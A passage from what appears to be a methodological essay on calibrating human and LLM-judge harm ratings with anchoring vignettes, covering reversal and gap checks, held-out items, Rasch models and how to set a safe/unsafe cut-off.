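- **Order.** Some reversals are harmless. With σ = 0.7, a rater who sees two vignettes one point apart will reverse them about 16% of the time through random error alone. A more serious sign is that one group often reverses the same pair. Grol-Prokopczyk notes that patterned reversals suggest the vignettes involve more than one dimension.
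- **Gaps.** The distance between two vignettes should be about the same for people, for models, and for groups of people with different politics. With 30 people in each of two groups, the test would usually detect only a difference of about 0.7 points or more, and with 200 in each group about 0.3.
- **Held-out items.** All raters should also grade ten or more real texts that play no part in estimating their thresholds. The researcher then predicts each rater's numbers for these texts from other raters' judgements of the texts and that rater's own thresholds, as estimated from the vignettes. If these predictions are no better than ones that give everybody the same thresholds, either the vignette thresholds don't carry over to real texts or there was little difference to correct.

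The held-out test is better than checking whether raters agree more after correction, since a good correction should preserve real disagreement. But it isn't enough for choosing between the vignettes and the Rasch model. The Rasch model will probably predict a rater's numbers better because its leniency value also includes differences in perceived harm. Only the experiment on threats would show whether the Rasch model has removed a real difference in perceived harm.

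A correction that fails one of these checks may still be better than none. *Anchoring Vignettes* argues that a correction helps if the difference between a rater's scale use for vignettes and for targets is smaller than the original error in the target ratings. It says this should be true in nearly all cases, because the same person gives both ratings. But that argument leaves out the random error that the correction adds, and it assumes vignette equivalence.

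### Whose 4 is the cut-off

Many developers only need to decide whether a text is safe, and reducing the ratings to two categories can make people and models look more alike. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), people and an LLM judge used the same guidelines to rate answers from 1 to 5. They agreed more closely after the researchers reduced the ratings to safe and unsafe. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.81 and 0.84 for the two-category ratings in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi.

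Some of that improvement is automatic, because a 4 and a 5 no longer count as different if both mean "unsafe". *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI* (2025) argues that two categories lack the detail needed to match human perceptions. Raters can also still differ about where the threshold between the two categories lies. Suppose people start calling texts unsafe at a harm level of 6 and the judge starts at 5. They will disagree only about texts between 5 and 6, so agreement will be high on a test set with few such texts and much lower on one with many.

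Vignettes can show where each rater's threshold lies, but someone still has to choose which threshold to apply. Suppose that half of a company's raters move from 3 to 4 at a corrected level of 0.8 and the other half at 1.2. The average, 1.0, matches no rater's threshold, and a company that used it would allow a text at 0.9 even though half of its raters would give that text a 4. The company could instead use the thresholds of its typical users or of the people whom the texts target, and each choice would block different texts. The company can count how many texts each choice affects, but it can't determine from the data which choice is right.

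Another option is to define the cut-off with a vignette instead of a number, for example by blocking any text at least as harmful as publishing a neighbour's home address. Each rater's rating of the text would be compared with that rater's own rating of the vignette, so a 4 would have no special meaning. Somebody has to choose the vignette, but people outside the company could understand the choice and argue with it. The rule works only if raters see about the same harm in the vignette, and close cases need more than one rater. With σ = 0.7, if a rater graded the text and the vignette once each, a text that the rater would place 0.4 points above the vignette on average would still be rated below it about a third of the time.
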